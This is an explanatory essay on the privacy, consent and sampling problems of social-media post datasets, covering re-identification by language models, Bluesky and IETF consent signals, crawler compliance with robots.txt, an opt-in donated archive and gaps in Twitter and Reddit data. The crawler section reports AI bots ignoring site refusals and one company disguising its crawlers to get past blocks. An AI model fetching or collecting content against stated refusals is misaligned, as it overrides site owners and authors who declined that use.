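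Some datasets already include guesses about the people in them. Hemmatian and colleagues published estimates of where users live, although they name an American state for only about 5% of them. Wrong guesses can also hurt people. An insurer or employer who believed a false label about someone's health would treat her as badly as if it were true, and she would have no reason to suspect that the label existed.

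### Deleted posts that stay in the file

The nurse might delete her complaint because a new employer checks applicants' accounts. Deleting the post doesn't remove it from datasets people have already downloaded, and it can draw attention to the post, since anyone with an older copy can check which posts are missing from the platform. Bluesky's firehose makes this easier because it broadcasts each deletion.

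Some researchers try to respect later deletions. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026), a study of 4 million posts, released only the web addresses of relevant posts and the labels its system had given them. As with a list of identifiers, an address no longer leads to a post's text once the post is deleted. But the label remains, and a Reddit address usually contains words from the post's title, so the list can preserve part of what someone wanted to remove.

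Others accept removal requests. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) uses Reddit posts about poverty and promises to honour reasonable requests when someone can identify the post or its author in the released data. But the person who wrote the post first has to hear about the dataset, find the post in it and tell strangers that she wrote it. Rechecking every post before each release would spare her these steps.

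### A list of people to approach

*Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much faster someone can contact people with rare genetic diseases by using a collection of posts than by reading Reddit for years and writing to them one at a time. The researchers gathered 3.9 million posts by 1.4 million accounts in 32 communities about genetics and health. A language model then searched for people who had described a genetic test result that experts might since have reinterpreted, and drafted a message to each about the change.

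The researchers wanted to help patients and didn't contact anyone. A clinician who reviewed 30 of the drafts judged only half of them fit to send. But someone selling fake cures could use the same list without a clinician's approval. Berkane and colleagues withheld their labels on teenagers' posts for a similar reason.

Datasets can also link information that people kept separate. Hemmatian and colleagues gave each author a code that stays the same across all six topics. Someone who wrote about her disability in one forum and her sexuality in another therefore appears in the file with both, even if nobody in either forum knew both.

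### Whether models repeat posts

A model trained on the nurse's post could in principle repeat it to a stranger. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) calls it well documented that models can recite training text word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested an open model by giving it the first 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents from its training data and checking whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model did so for many documents, especially licences, which appear on the web in a great many identical copies.

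A model that produces a sentence matching one in the dataset may not have memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a capable model will repeat almost anything when asked, and counts a passage as extracted only if the model produces it with high enough probability. Models can also complete predictable text they never saw word for word.

Staab and colleagues provide the best direct evidence on ordinary posts. They checked whether the models they tested had memorised the Reddit comments in their dataset, and found that they had memorised only a few common web addresses and quotations. The comments dated from 2012 to 2016, so they could easily have been in the training data. Researchers have found that the risk of memorisation grows with model size as well as repetition.

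Models can also retain facts about a person without reproducing any sentence from their training data. In Wen and Li's test, with web search switched off, three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people. These people had public pages about themselves, so the models may have learned about them from biographies or news stories. A model is much less likely to have been trained on enough text about the nurse to identify her.

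### What has happened to real people

Researchers made the identifications described so far, and Lermen and colleagues published no names. They warn of stalking, exposure of activists and personalised scams, but their experiments measure how often identification succeeds, not what happens to people afterwards.

Outsiders have identified people in released data. In 2006, AOL published the search queries of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia. Search queries are only a partial parallel to public posts, because people search for things they would never post. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study of an anonymous economics forum, in which Florian Ederer and two other economists recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of posts by exploiting a flaw in how the site generated usernames.

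Harm that follows from a dataset of posts is hard to document. If a man uses one to find his former partner, she may assume that a friend told him where she was, and he has no reason to correct her. Some cases must go unrecorded, and nobody knows how many.

Releasing someone's public posts in a dataset adds little to the danger from a stalker who already knows their account and can read it directly. It adds much more if the person has deleted the posts, or if labels in the dataset let the stalker find similar people he didn't know about. The anger of Bluesky users in 2024 is well documented, but it isn't evidence that anyone was traced through a released dataset.

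### What each protection stops

Removing names and places does little harm to research and stops a curious reader from looking up a neighbour, but it doesn't prevent much else. Staab and colleagues ran Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removed locations, ages, organisations and similar details, and GPT-4 still correctly guessed 55% of locations, down from 86%. The tool helped most when people had stated a trait outright and much less when they had only hinted at it.

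Wen and Li found that at least one model could still identify 85.3% of a sample of interviews after they masked the names, although they drew the sample from interviews that models had already identified. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy. It would also ruin many studies, because a researcher interested in night shifts can't use a file that lists a nurse as a baker.

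Publishing synthetic posts protects people better than publishing real ones. Staab and colleagues kept their dataset of Reddit profiles private and released 525 invented examples instead. These are good enough to test whether a model can guess personal traits, but not to measure how often real people reveal those traits or how their language changes over time.

Withholding text keeps posts out of search engines and makes it harder to train a model on the release. But an archive can supply the missing text, as it can for the identifiers from the study of teenagers. Ravi and colleagues plan to release the code that rebuilds their dataset from Arctic Shift so that others can check their work.

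A dataset may be unsafe to publish even when everyone who contributed to it consented. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) share their data on request, which lets them ask who wants it and why. All 1,101 contributors had consented and submitted their own posts, and the researchers blurred faces and removed names. But they worried that posts might still identify contributors in ways they hadn't foreseen, or describe other people who had never agreed to take part.

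Reviewing requests takes time, which is manageable for 7,200 posts but harder for half a billion. Hemmatian and colleagues instead have people who want the data register an email address and accept an agreement that forbids identifying anyone. This gives the researchers a record of who took the data and some grounds for complaint, but it doesn't stop someone from accepting the agreement with the intention of breaking it.

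In 2026 some teams published none of the posts they studied. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examines posts on X by people who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model, some of whom described close relationships with it. It reports only totals and categories, without quotations or links, and its team would give reviewers a version with identifying details removed if they needed one. For *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, which covers forums for bereaved people and survivors of abuse, researchers arranged the work so that none of them read a post. They sent 300 post titles, and some of the text beneath them, to four commercial AI models, so a team can still share posts with outside companies when it publishes none.

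The argument for this caution is that a search engine can trace a quotation, and a language model can link accounts that no search engine would connect. Lermen and colleagues released neither their data nor their code. They note that withholding data has generally been the only effective defence for structured records such as film ratings, and think the release of posts should be reconsidered in the same way.

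Hemmatian and colleagues make the best case against withholding the data. When every team collects and filters its own posts, two studies of how people talk about race can disagree and nobody can tell whether the talk changed or the filters differed. Three standard sentiment tools labelled between 20% and 64% of the same posts negative, so a reader who sees only totals has to trust a choice of tool that could have tripled the result. Letting reviewers see the data helps before publication, but it doesn't help someone who doubts the findings five years later.

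## Can permission be asked for at scale?

Researchers who keep posts private to protect the people who wrote them also stop others from checking the findings. Permission would ease that conflict, because researchers wouldn't have to guess whether the writers would have agreed. Some risks would remain, which is why Bagdon and colleagues share their volunteers' posts only on request.

Almost nobody can ask a million people individually for permission, so people have tried to build the request into settings, file formats and upload forms. In opt-out schemes, authors or websites state what they refuse to share, and collectors may take the rest. In opt-in schemes, collectors take only what authors have given them.

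### Bluesky's User Intents

Around the time of the uproar over van Strien's dataset, Bluesky said that it wanted users to be able to signal consent much as websites do with robots.txt, according to *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*. In March 2025 it published a proposal called User Intents, which an essay in Fediverse Report, a newsletter about decentralised social networks, describes. Each user could answer four questions about her public data:

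- May people use it for generative AI?
- May they include it in bulk datasets that they pass on to others?
- May public archives preserve it?
- May services carry it across to other social networks, such as Mastodon?

Each answer can be yes, no or "undefined", which is the default. The answers apply to the whole account, in every app that uses Bluesky's protocol. They are stored in the user's public records, so a program that collects posts can read them too. If the nurse had said no to bulk datasets and yes to archives, van Strien's script could have skipped her posts, and the Wayback Machine could still have archived them.

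Slashdot reports that Bluesky's proposal asks anyone collecting AI training data to honour a user's refusal. Bluesky compared this to robots.txt, which has ethical weight but no legal force, according to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky users debate plans around user data and AI training*. Some users saw the plan as an invitation to AI companies. Jay Graber, then head of Bluesky, replied that the companies were already scraping the site, because "everything on Bluesky is public like a website is public".

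Four questions can't cover every use. Chou and colleagues only tested existing models on Bluesky posts, and it isn't clear that any of the four answers would have applied. Aaron Steven White, who responded to the proposal in April 2026, describes someone who would let academics fine-tune a model on her photos (train it further on a small set) but not use them in a model's original training, and who refuses all commercial training. The proposal would only let her allow or refuse generative AI as a whole.

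*Add community.lexicon.preference.ai lexicon* (ngerakines, 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme, which became part of a shared collection of formats for Bluesky's protocol in April 2026. It splits AI use into training, looking posts up to answer a question, generating content in someone's style, and turning posts into numbers for search. A user can refuse training in general but make an exception for one company, and each preference includes the date the user last changed it. A collector can use these dates to show that it took a post before the author refused.

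White doubts that adding categories will ever be enough, because librarians, AI safety researchers and artists divide up the possible uses differently. People are also less likely to finish a settings page the more questions it has.

User Intents still appears to be a proposal. bnewbold's *ATProto User Intents / AI-PREF Demo* links to a demonstration site where users can record their answers and to an experimental version of the Bluesky app that passes them on to web crawlers. Bluesky's *AT Protocol Roadmap (Spring 2026)* (2026) doesn't mention the proposal and gives priority to posts that only chosen people can see. That might protect the nurse better, because a complaint that only her colleagues can read never enters the firehose, though strangers who might have sympathised wouldn't see it either.

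### Signals that websites send

The other signals mostly come from whoever runs a website.

| Signal | Who sets it | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The website | Which crawlers may fetch which pages | In use since 1994 |
| User Intents | Each account holder | Generative AI, bulk datasets, archives, copying to other networks | Proposal with demonstration tools |
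| IETF vocabulary | Mostly the website | Training generative models; search | Draft without consensus |
| Really Simple Licensing | The publisher or platform | Licence terms and payment | Version 1.0 since December 2025 |

A robots.txt file controls which crawlers may access which pages, but it can't allow a crawler to read a page and forbid training on it. AI companies have partly solved this by running differently named crawlers for training and for search. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found rules for GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, on almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites in July 2025. Such rules are less common on smaller sites. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 start-ups on 7 October 2026 and found that 82.1% named no AI crawler and 3.2% blocked a training crawler. Start-ups want people to find them,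 so these figures are weak evidence about sites whose main asset is their text.

The effect on training data has been larger than those counts suggest, because the sites that refuse tend to have fresh text. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in widely used training collections covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for text from the best-maintained sites. It also reports that sites often block archives and researchers along with AI companies.

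The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a signal for how a website's content may be used, rather than whether it may be accessed. Under the latest draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a website could attach a short line such as "train-ai=n, search=y" to a page. Training means adjusting a model that people use to generate content. Search means helping people find the page, with a link and perhaps an excerpt, but not a summary. Any use the site doesn't mention is "unknown", and if two signals conflict, the stricter one applies.

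The group has argued at length about these definitions. At a meeting in April 2026, some members didn't want a refusal of AI training to cover spam filters, while others worried that a developer could train a model for a harmless purpose and later use it to write text. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), a poll favoured covering AI models in general. The August draft went back to covering models that generate content, but made the test how people use a model rather than what its developer designed it for. That closes the loophole in principle, but a developer may not know during training how others will later use the model.

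Two other disputes matter to people who write posts. Members discussed a separate category for AI systems that fetch pages to answer questions, but the August draft doesn't include one. Such fetching is now a large part of Reddit's argument with Google. Some members also wanted the document to list good reasons for ignoring a refusal, such as academic research or access for disabled people, so that cautious universities wouldn't feel bound by every refusal. Others objected that a standards body should not grant exceptions. Keller and Thomson leave the question open.

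The group had planned to finish in August 2025 but later moved the date to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The draft it published that month carries a warning that its contents don't reflect consensus.

Even a finished standard would do little for the nurse on Reddit. Keller and Thomson point out that a preference in robots.txt shows only what the server's operator wants, and that a contract permitting a use would probably override a machine-readable refusal. Reddit could therefore forbid every crawler from using her posts for training and still sell them to Google for that purpose.

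Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers state a price for AI use of their content as well as refuse it. TechCrunch's *RSS co-creator launches new protocol for AI data licensing* (2025) lists Reddit, Quora and Yahoo among its first backers. The RSL Collective (2025), the nonprofit that maintains the standard, published version 1.0 in December 2025 and claimed more than 1,500 endorsements, including from the Associated Press and The Guardian. According to Press Gazette, publishers can use it to allow ordinary search while refusing AI search, and to demand money or contributions in kind. Asked whether it would work if AI companies ignored it, co-founder Doug Leeds said ignoring it would be "increasingly hard". He may be right, but endorsements from publishers aren't evidence that AI companies will pay.

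### Whether crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of robots.txt so far, in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. For 40 days in early 2025, they tracked 130 self-identified bots on 36 websites run by their university. On one busy site they changed the file every two weeks. The first new version asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the next asked them to visit only one folder, and the last asked them to stay off the whole site. The two stricter versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines.

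Each bot's score was the share of its requests that followed the rule. When the whole site was closed, a bot that fetched only robots.txt would score 100%. The average across types of bot was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single folder and 26% for the closed site. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, though some of the bots that scored well on the delay were already slow.

| Crawler | Run by | Promised to obey | One folder open | Whole site closed |
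|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 30.5% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13.1% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90.0% | 20.2% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 2.8% |

The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic stayed out when the site told them to. An earlier, smaller study likewise found that six AI crawlers obeyed, as their operators had promised. But some scores in the table may be unfair to the companies. Anyone can give a scraper another crawler's name, such as Applebot, and Kim and colleagues found signs that this had happened. Some crawlers also reread the file so rarely that they may have been following an old version, and a bot needed only five visits under each version to be included.

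The larger gap is that the experiment could score only programs that identified themselves. Browsers running without a screen, which scrapers often use, obeyed the closed-site rule in 1.1% of their requests. *terms.txt* notes that in August 2025 Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, caught Perplexity using undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that had refused its crawler.

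Later figures come mostly from TollBit, a company that charges bots for access to websites and so benefits if publishers think robots.txt is failing. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3%. By the last quarter the figure was 30%, and ChatGPT had the worst record, according to Digiday. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) covers only bots that fetch a page at somebody's request, so its 15% isn't comparable with the 30% and isn't evidence of an improvement.

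Companies can also change their promises. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT about them, obeyed the full ban in early 2025. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, reports that OpenAI's documentation now says robots.txt may not apply to these requests. There's a reasonable case for this, since a person is asking to see one page, but website owners who wrote their rules before the change may not know about it.

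None of these measurements covers a stream such as Bluesky's firehose, which collectors can read without visiting a web page. It is unclear whether collectors would look up each author's answers there.

### Most people say nothing

Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports in *State of Web Access 2026* that 12.7% of top sites refuse AI crawlers by name, 27.2% refuse all bots, and 1.8% explicitly welcome AI crawlers. The remaining 58.3% have no robots.txt or have one with no rule on AI. A collector could therefore use about 60% of these sites under an opt-out rule, but fewer than 2% under an opt-in rule.

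The owners of those sites presumably have the same opinions under both rules. Fediverse Report points out that most people never change a default setting, so whoever chooses the default decides what happens to most posts. If companies with engineers leave robots.txt alone, the nurse is unlikely to look for a page about protocol bridging.

Bluesky tried to avoid choosing a default for its users. Someone who hasn't answered counts as "undefined", which means neither consent nor refusal, and each collector decides what to do with their posts. Fediverse Report objects that collectors will usually decide in their own favour. That seems right, and it makes "undefined" close to an opt-out rule for any company that wants the data. Academic ethics boards might instead treat it as a refusal.

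The alternatives have drawbacks too. If Bluesky set a default for everyone, it would be deciding for users of apps it doesn't run, on a network it says it doesn't want to control. If each app asked separately, users would face the same questions repeatedly. Fediverse Report prefers letting each server set its own default, which is possible on networks like Mastodon, where people join one of many independently run servers. A server for close friends could refuse reuse by default, while one for writers who want readers could allow it. People already join servers, and some think about which one to join, so the default would at least reflect whom they chose to join.

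A platform could instead require everyone to answer before posting again. It would get answers, but some would mean little because people would click through the request without reading it, as they often do with cookie banners.

### What an unenforced signal can do

The writer Molly White supports User Intents as a foundation but thinks its weakness is that it relies on scrapers to act in good faith. She would like people who propose such signals to admit that enforcement will be necessary and to suggest how it might work.

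A signal is still useful to collectors who want to behave well. Van Strien would probably have left out people who objected if he'd had a list. Fediverse Report says many people on Mastodon and similar networks don't want their posts processed elsewhere but have no machine-readable way to say so. New developers keep building things that offend users, then apologising. Even researchers who think asking for permission is impractical, as in *MurkySky*, could look up a record that's already in the stream.

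Once a signal exists, other institutions can also enforce it. Keller and Thomson wrote their vocabulary both for countries where a stated preference creates legal obligations and for those where it doesn't, and European copyright law already gives some force to machine-readable refusals. A site such as Hugging Face could require anyone who uploads a Bluesky dataset to remove posts from accounts that refused. This would require no new law, and anyone could check compliance because the refusals are public.

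Because these preferences are public, anyone could compile a list of the accounts that refuse, and in 2024 people made datasets partly to annoy such users. A settings page may also lead users to think that refusing will protect them from people who never check the setting.

### A dataset made by asking

The Community Archive republishes posts that people on X have donated. In *Twitter shut off API access*, Shehata, one of its founders, describes realising that there's no need to trick people out of their data when "you can just ask them nicely". He thought people would share if they got something from it. The first donors wanted to build tools with the data, including commercial ones, or to answer questions about their own communities.

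Donors export their history from X and upload the file. xiqo, in *Upload to the Community Archive!*, told early donors that direct messages would never leave their computers, and suggested deleting the messages from the file first for extra peace of mind. Donors couldn't choose which posts to include then, but they can now limit the upload to certain dates and leave out their likes.

The unusually frank privacy notice that Duderstadt and colleagues print tells donors that anyone will be able to see their posts and likes, and that people may use them for purposes including "fine-tuning language models". It also warns that malicious people could use the data to draw conclusions about a donor's psychology or to write targeted scam messages. Few people whose posts are in other datasets have received any warning.

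By the time of the paper, 244 accounts had donated 5,374,594 posts, or about 22,000 each. The most prolific fifth, about 49 people, wrote 64% of the posts, roughly 70,000 each, while the other 195 averaged just under 10,000. Statistics calculated across all the posts therefore mostly reflect those 49 people. In total, the 244 donors wrote about as many posts over the years as everyone on Twitter wrote in 21 minutes of the complete day that Pfeffer and colleagues collected in 2022.

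### Consent for every post

Duderstadt and colleagues write that every post in the dataset has its author's consent. This looks right for the posts themselves, since each donor had to log in to X, request their file and upload it. But a donor's consent does not cover the other people in the file.

A like belongs to the person who clicked, but it also points to something another person wrote. The paper's description of its tables doesn't include one for likes, so the research version may leave them out. A donor's follower list names people who never heard of the project, and a donor with 5,000 followers could add 5,000 other people to the follower table. A donor's reply, such as "so sorry to hear about the diagnosis", can reveal a lot about the post it answers.

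Duderstadt and colleagues scrambled the account numbers and replaced account names with tokens, partly to protect people who hadn't opted in. But anyone can still search X for a donor's words and find the conversation with its names. The paper's appendix also lists words that had recently become popular among donors, and several look like particular people's account names.

The claim of consent is true of the people who wrote the posts, but not of the people they mention, answer, like and follow. A dataset of conversations probably can't fix this without removing the conversations. It would be more accurate to say that everyone who wrote a donated post agreed to donate it.

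Withdrawal is the other weak point. Donors can delete their archive through the website whenever they like, but they also agree that the project may publish it under the MIT licence, a short open-source software licence. It lets anyone copy, alter, sell and pass on the material as long as they include the licence notice, and it has no clause for taking permission back. Someone who downloads a donor's posts before she deletes them can therefore keep and republish them. The licence also doesn't forbid identifying the people mentioned in the posts.

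The project could have chosen terms that require users to remove deleted donors' data from their copies. It would then have needed to know who its users were, as Hemmatian and colleagues do through their registration form. Shehata instead wanted an open dataset that any business could build on, like a public map, and donors could reasonably agree to that.

### Two tests of who talks alike

Duderstadt and colleagues used the archive to test whether people who follow one another talk about similar things, a tendency sociologists call homophily. They describe the analysis as a simple illustration of what the archive is good for, but neither test supports the conclusion they draw from it.

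They sorted the posts into 598 topics and calculated the share of each person's posts in each topic. To compare two people, they multiplied the two people's shares for each topic, took the square root, and added up the results. The total is 1 if both people divide their posts among topics in the same way, and 0 if they have no topic in common. They kept the 9,939 most similar pairs, to match the number of links in the follow network. This gave them two networks of the same people, one showing who follows whom and the other showing who posts about similar topics.

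Next they split the donors into a well-connected core and a looser periphery, based on who followed whom. They fitted a stochastic block model, which assumes that the chance of a link depends only on the groups the two people belong to. It uses four probabilities: core to core, core to periphery, periphery to core, and periphery to periphery. They generated 10,000 random networks from these probabilities. The resemblance network was very different from all of them, and the researchers concluded that the donors showed no homophily overall.

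That doesn't follow. The test compares only how many links fall into each of the four blocks, not whether the pairs who follow each other are the pairs who resemble each other. Shuffling the resemblance links at random within each block would give exactly the same result, even though the links would then have nothing to do with who follows whom. So the test can neither detect nor rule out homophily between particular people.

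The two networks may also differ simply because following can be one-way, while resemblance is always mutual. People on the edge of a community often follow its most prominent members without being followed back. Even if everyone talked mostly like the people they followed, the test could reject the match for this reason alone.

A better test would check whether, within the same block, pairs who follow each other are more alike than pairs who don't. The archive has the data for it.

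Duderstadt and colleagues then guessed that new topics might start in the core and spread outwards after a delay, which would make the two groups look alike over a long enough period. They picked 100 words that appear in the archive only after 2018 and found every post containing any of them. They compared the dates of the core's and periphery's posts with a Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs every core post with every periphery post and counts how often the core post is earlier. The core's posts tended to be earlier, with a probability of 6 in 10 trillion that chance alone would produce such a difference.

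The tiny published probability depends on treating every post as independent evidence. If one core member used "covid" 500 times in 2020, the test counts 500 early adoptions by the core, though one person adopted the word once. The archive has 244 people, and 49 of them wrote most of it, so there are far fewer independent pieces of evidence than posts. The difference might survive a proper test, but the published probability is almost no help in judging whether it would.

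The dates also cover every use of a word, but the question is who used it first. If the core posted more in 2020 and the periphery more in 2023, the core would seem to adopt every word earlier. Words such as "covid" and "chatgpt" reached both groups from the news. The list includes "others", "carbs" and "hardship", which were in use long before 2018, so the method for finding new words also let in old ones that were missing from the early posts.

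Outsiders could fix all of these problems by taking each person's first use of each word, dropping the old words, and checking the result by shuffling people, not posts, between the two groups. They can do that because the donors agreed to let the project publish the text. If Duderstadt and colleagues had published only their findings, readers could have criticised the method but not tried a better one.

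### What opt-in buys and what it costs

The main benefit of opt-in is this kind of openness. The archive's posts would cost about $27,000 through X's API, and the buyer couldn't republish them in bulk or train a model on them. Donors gave the project both rights for free, along with years of history and their follow lists. The organisers also know who the donors are, so a researcher with a new idea could go back and ask them.

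Asking for permission takes a lot of work. The organisers approached the owners of well-known and well-connected accounts one by one and walked them through the steps. Donors have to upload again to keep the archive current. Duderstadt and colleagues report that uploads have fallen, so the archive has fewer recent posts.

Recruiting by hand also affects who is in the archive. Some of the words on the list belong to one particular circle of X users, as one would expect if organisers start with central figures and their friends. Duderstadt and colleagues compare the archive to a famous record of friendships in a single karate club, which researchers have used for decades to test methods without assuming that it represents people in general. It is sensible to use the archive the same way, but this limits what anyone can learn from it about X as a whole.

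The archive is far too small to train a large language model from scratch, which Kim and colleagues say takes terabytes of text. If every donated post were 280 characters long, the usual limit on X, the archive would come to about 1.5 gigabytes. Reaching one terabyte would take around 162,000 donors as prolific as the present ones, and more in practice, since most posts are shorter. That's a small fraction of X's users, but the project has needed personal persuasion to recruit its 244 donors.

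Five million posts are plenty for fine-tuning. Duderstadt and colleagues list TweetEval, a standard set of tests for models that classify tweets, which has about 200,000 tweets. Opt-in could therefore supply enough data for a tool that sorts posts by topic, or for a model that writes in the style of this circle. xiqo suggested fine-tuning a model on a very active donor's posts to make a "digital twin" of her. Under the MIT licence anyone could do that, including someone she dislikes, and the people who donated most would be the easiest to imitate.

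Some ways of collecting donations are more cautious. Shehata mentions that the Washington Post asked its readers for their data exports, kept the files private and published only the analysis. This protects donors and the people they mention much better, but it again produces findings that nobody can check.

Platforms are best placed to ask for permission at scale. Reddit could ask everyone who logs in one question and pass the answers on to Google and OpenAI with the posts. It would learn within weeks how many of its users object, which no survey has established. But each refusal would leave Reddit with less to sell, and its terms already let it license the posts without asking.

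## How the choice of posts changes what researchers conclude

Suppose a researcher collects posts to find out how often nurses complain about night shifts. A nurse who complained might still be missing from the data. She may not use the platform, or she may have deleted her post before the researcher collected it. The channel that supplied the posts may have left hers out, or the researcher may have skipped her platform because its owner doesn't give researchers access. These gaps can skew the result if the missing nurses complain more or less often than the others, and in several tests the missing posts did differ from those that remained.

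### Who writes the posts

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* studies a Reddit forum, and research it cites found that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. The paper's findings are therefore only a rough guide to ChatGPT's users in general. The researchers also left out posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

On most platforms, a small share of users writes most of the posts. The best benchmark for this is the day of Twitter from September 2022, because the researchers collected nearly every tweet and didn't search by topic. Of those tweets, 20.8% were original, half were retweets and a quarter were replies. Among uses of the 500 most common hashtags, about a quarter concerned celebrities and another quarter sex, mostly escorts. Politics made up 4.7%, not counting hashtags about the protests in Iran that month.

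Pfeffer and colleagues report that 0.44% of the accounts wrote half of the day's tweets, but that figure is probably ten times too small. Their table attributes 15% of the tweets, or 56 million, to about a million accounts that posted between 3 and 11 times each, but those accounts could have written at most about 11 million. The numbers are consistent if every share of accounts is ten times larger, which would mean that about 4% of accounts wrote half of the tweets. A random tweet would then be as likely to come from that 4% as from everyone else, so sampling tweets is very different from sampling people.

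To correct for skews like these, a researcher needs to know who uses the platform. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) points out that usually only the company knows this. Bluesky is a partial exception because anyone can draw a random sample from its public register of accounts. However, the register doesn't give anyone's age or job, and *A Blue Start* found 3,441 accounts that weren't in it.

### What Twitter's free stream left out

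For years, most studies of Twitter relied on its free Streaming API, which delivered new tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or accounts. If the matching tweets exceeded 1% of all tweets at that moment, Twitter sent only some of them and didn't explain how it chose them.

Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013), in *Is the Sample Good Enough?*, compared Twitter's free stream with its expensive full stream by running the same search about Syria through both for 28 days from 14 December 2011. The free stream delivered 528,592 tweets and the full one 1,280,344. On an average day the free stream had 43.5% of the tweets, but its share fell when people tweeted more about Syria, so it was least complete on the days researchers would most want to study.

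The researchers compared hashtag rankings from Twitter's free stream and its full stream, using a score that is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The free stream did well on long lists, but on some days it did badly on the top ten, and occasionally the score was negative. Random samples of the same size from the full stream ranked the top ten very well, so the errors came from how Twitter chose the tweets, not how many it sent.

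The researchers also looked for the accounts that the most people retweeted. On average, one day of the free stream identified 53 of the true top 100, and pooling all 28 days raised this to 73. One day's data identified only about four of the true top ten, and pooling didn't help. The free stream would have been good enough for a study of what people in general were saying about Syria, but a journalist who used it to name the most influential activists would often have been wrong.

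### A sample that people could steer

Twitter also gave away a 1% sample of all tweets, whatever their topic. *When is it Biased?* (2014) compared this sample with the full stream, concluded that it was random, and used it to spot periods when the keyword stream was misleading. The sample was too small to replace the keyword stream. For a topic that made up a tenth of all tweets, it supplied only a tenth as many tweets as the keyword stream did.

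Four years later, Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter showed in *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (2018) that the 1% sample wasn't random either. Whether a tweet was included depended on the millisecond at which it reached Twitter's servers. In *Twitter's tampered samples*, their summary of the work, they report that careful timing could raise a tweet's chance of inclusion from 1% to 80%. At that rate, 125 tweets would put about 100 into the sample, and a researcher who treats the sample as random would estimate that people wrote 10,000. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, a hundred accounts were enough to distort the sample's data on the hashtag #trump.

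The experiments show that manipulation was possible, not that anyone else did it. The sample could also go wrong by accident. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* describes a test account that tweeted exactly every 42 seconds for several hours, and none of its tweets landed in the sample's time window. Tweets from other accounts on a fixed timer would land in it repeatedly. Studies of bots are therefore the most at risk of distortion. The flaw also affects the Internet Archive's collection of tweets, which is a copy of this sample.

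### Gaps in the Reddit archive

When Jason Baumgartner released his Reddit archive in 2015, he advertised it as containing every publicly available comment. He had good reason to think so, because Reddit numbers its posts and comments in order and his program requested every number in turn.

Gaffney and Matias (2018), in *Caveat emptor, computational social science*, noticed that some communities in Baumgartner's Reddit dataset seemed to have comments before they had any posts, which is impossible on Reddit. They looked for gaps in the numbering and found as many as 943,755 comments and 1,539,583 posts missing from the period through February 2016. By June 2017 the totals had grown to about 36 million comments and 28 million posts. Some of the missing numbers may belong to private communities or to no item at all, but Baumgartner retrieved many of the items when the researchers told him about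 them.

The gaps up to February 2016 amount to only 0.043% of comments and 0.65% of posts, and *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) concludes that large studies can safely ignore them for data from 2008 onwards. This is reasonable for site-wide totals, but the gaps weren't spread evenly. At least a fifth of comments were missing in 78 communities, and at least a fifth of posts in 1,755. Gaps also clustered in certain periods, including the months before moderators closed many communities in a 2015 protest that several researchers have studied.

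Gaffney and Matias rated the risk for each kind of study:

| Kind of study | Risk | What a gap can do |
|---|---|---|
| People's posting histories | High | Make someone seem to join late or leave early |
| Networks of users or communities | High | Remove a link between two people |
| Counts of activity in communities | Moderate | Make one community look quieter than another |
| Training models to classify text | Minimal | Remove some examples |

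They estimated about a 4% chance that the data lacked at least one of an average user's comments. The chance rises with every comment a person writes, so the busiest users' histories are the most likely to have gaps. Some evidence supports the low rating for classifiers. A team that had trained models to recognise hateful comments filled some of the gaps, repeated the work and found no substantial difference.

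Baumgartner filled the gaps he could, but copies that people had already downloaded remained incomplete. The archive also stopped collecting comments for about three days in January 2021, while Reddit users were driving up GameStop's share price. For *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021), researchers recovered 322,773 comments from those days through Reddit's own API.

That repair worked because the comments were recent. *PETLP* (2025) reports that in June 2023 the official API returned few posts more than about six months old from 18 news communities. Arctic Shift is therefore the practical source for older material, but nobody appears to have published an audit of it comparable to Gaffney and Matias's audit of its predecessor.

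### Bluesky and the official research tools

A collector can miss part of Bluesky's firehose, even though the stream leaves nothing out on purpose. The program behind *MurkySky* had to look up the original of every repost, and it sometimes fell behind the stream and lost its connection. The researchers reported only on June to August 2024, when the program ran without a break. A collector that reconnects within 72 hours can recover what it missed, as *The Dawn of Decentralized Social Media* (2024) explains, so most of these gaps are avoidable.

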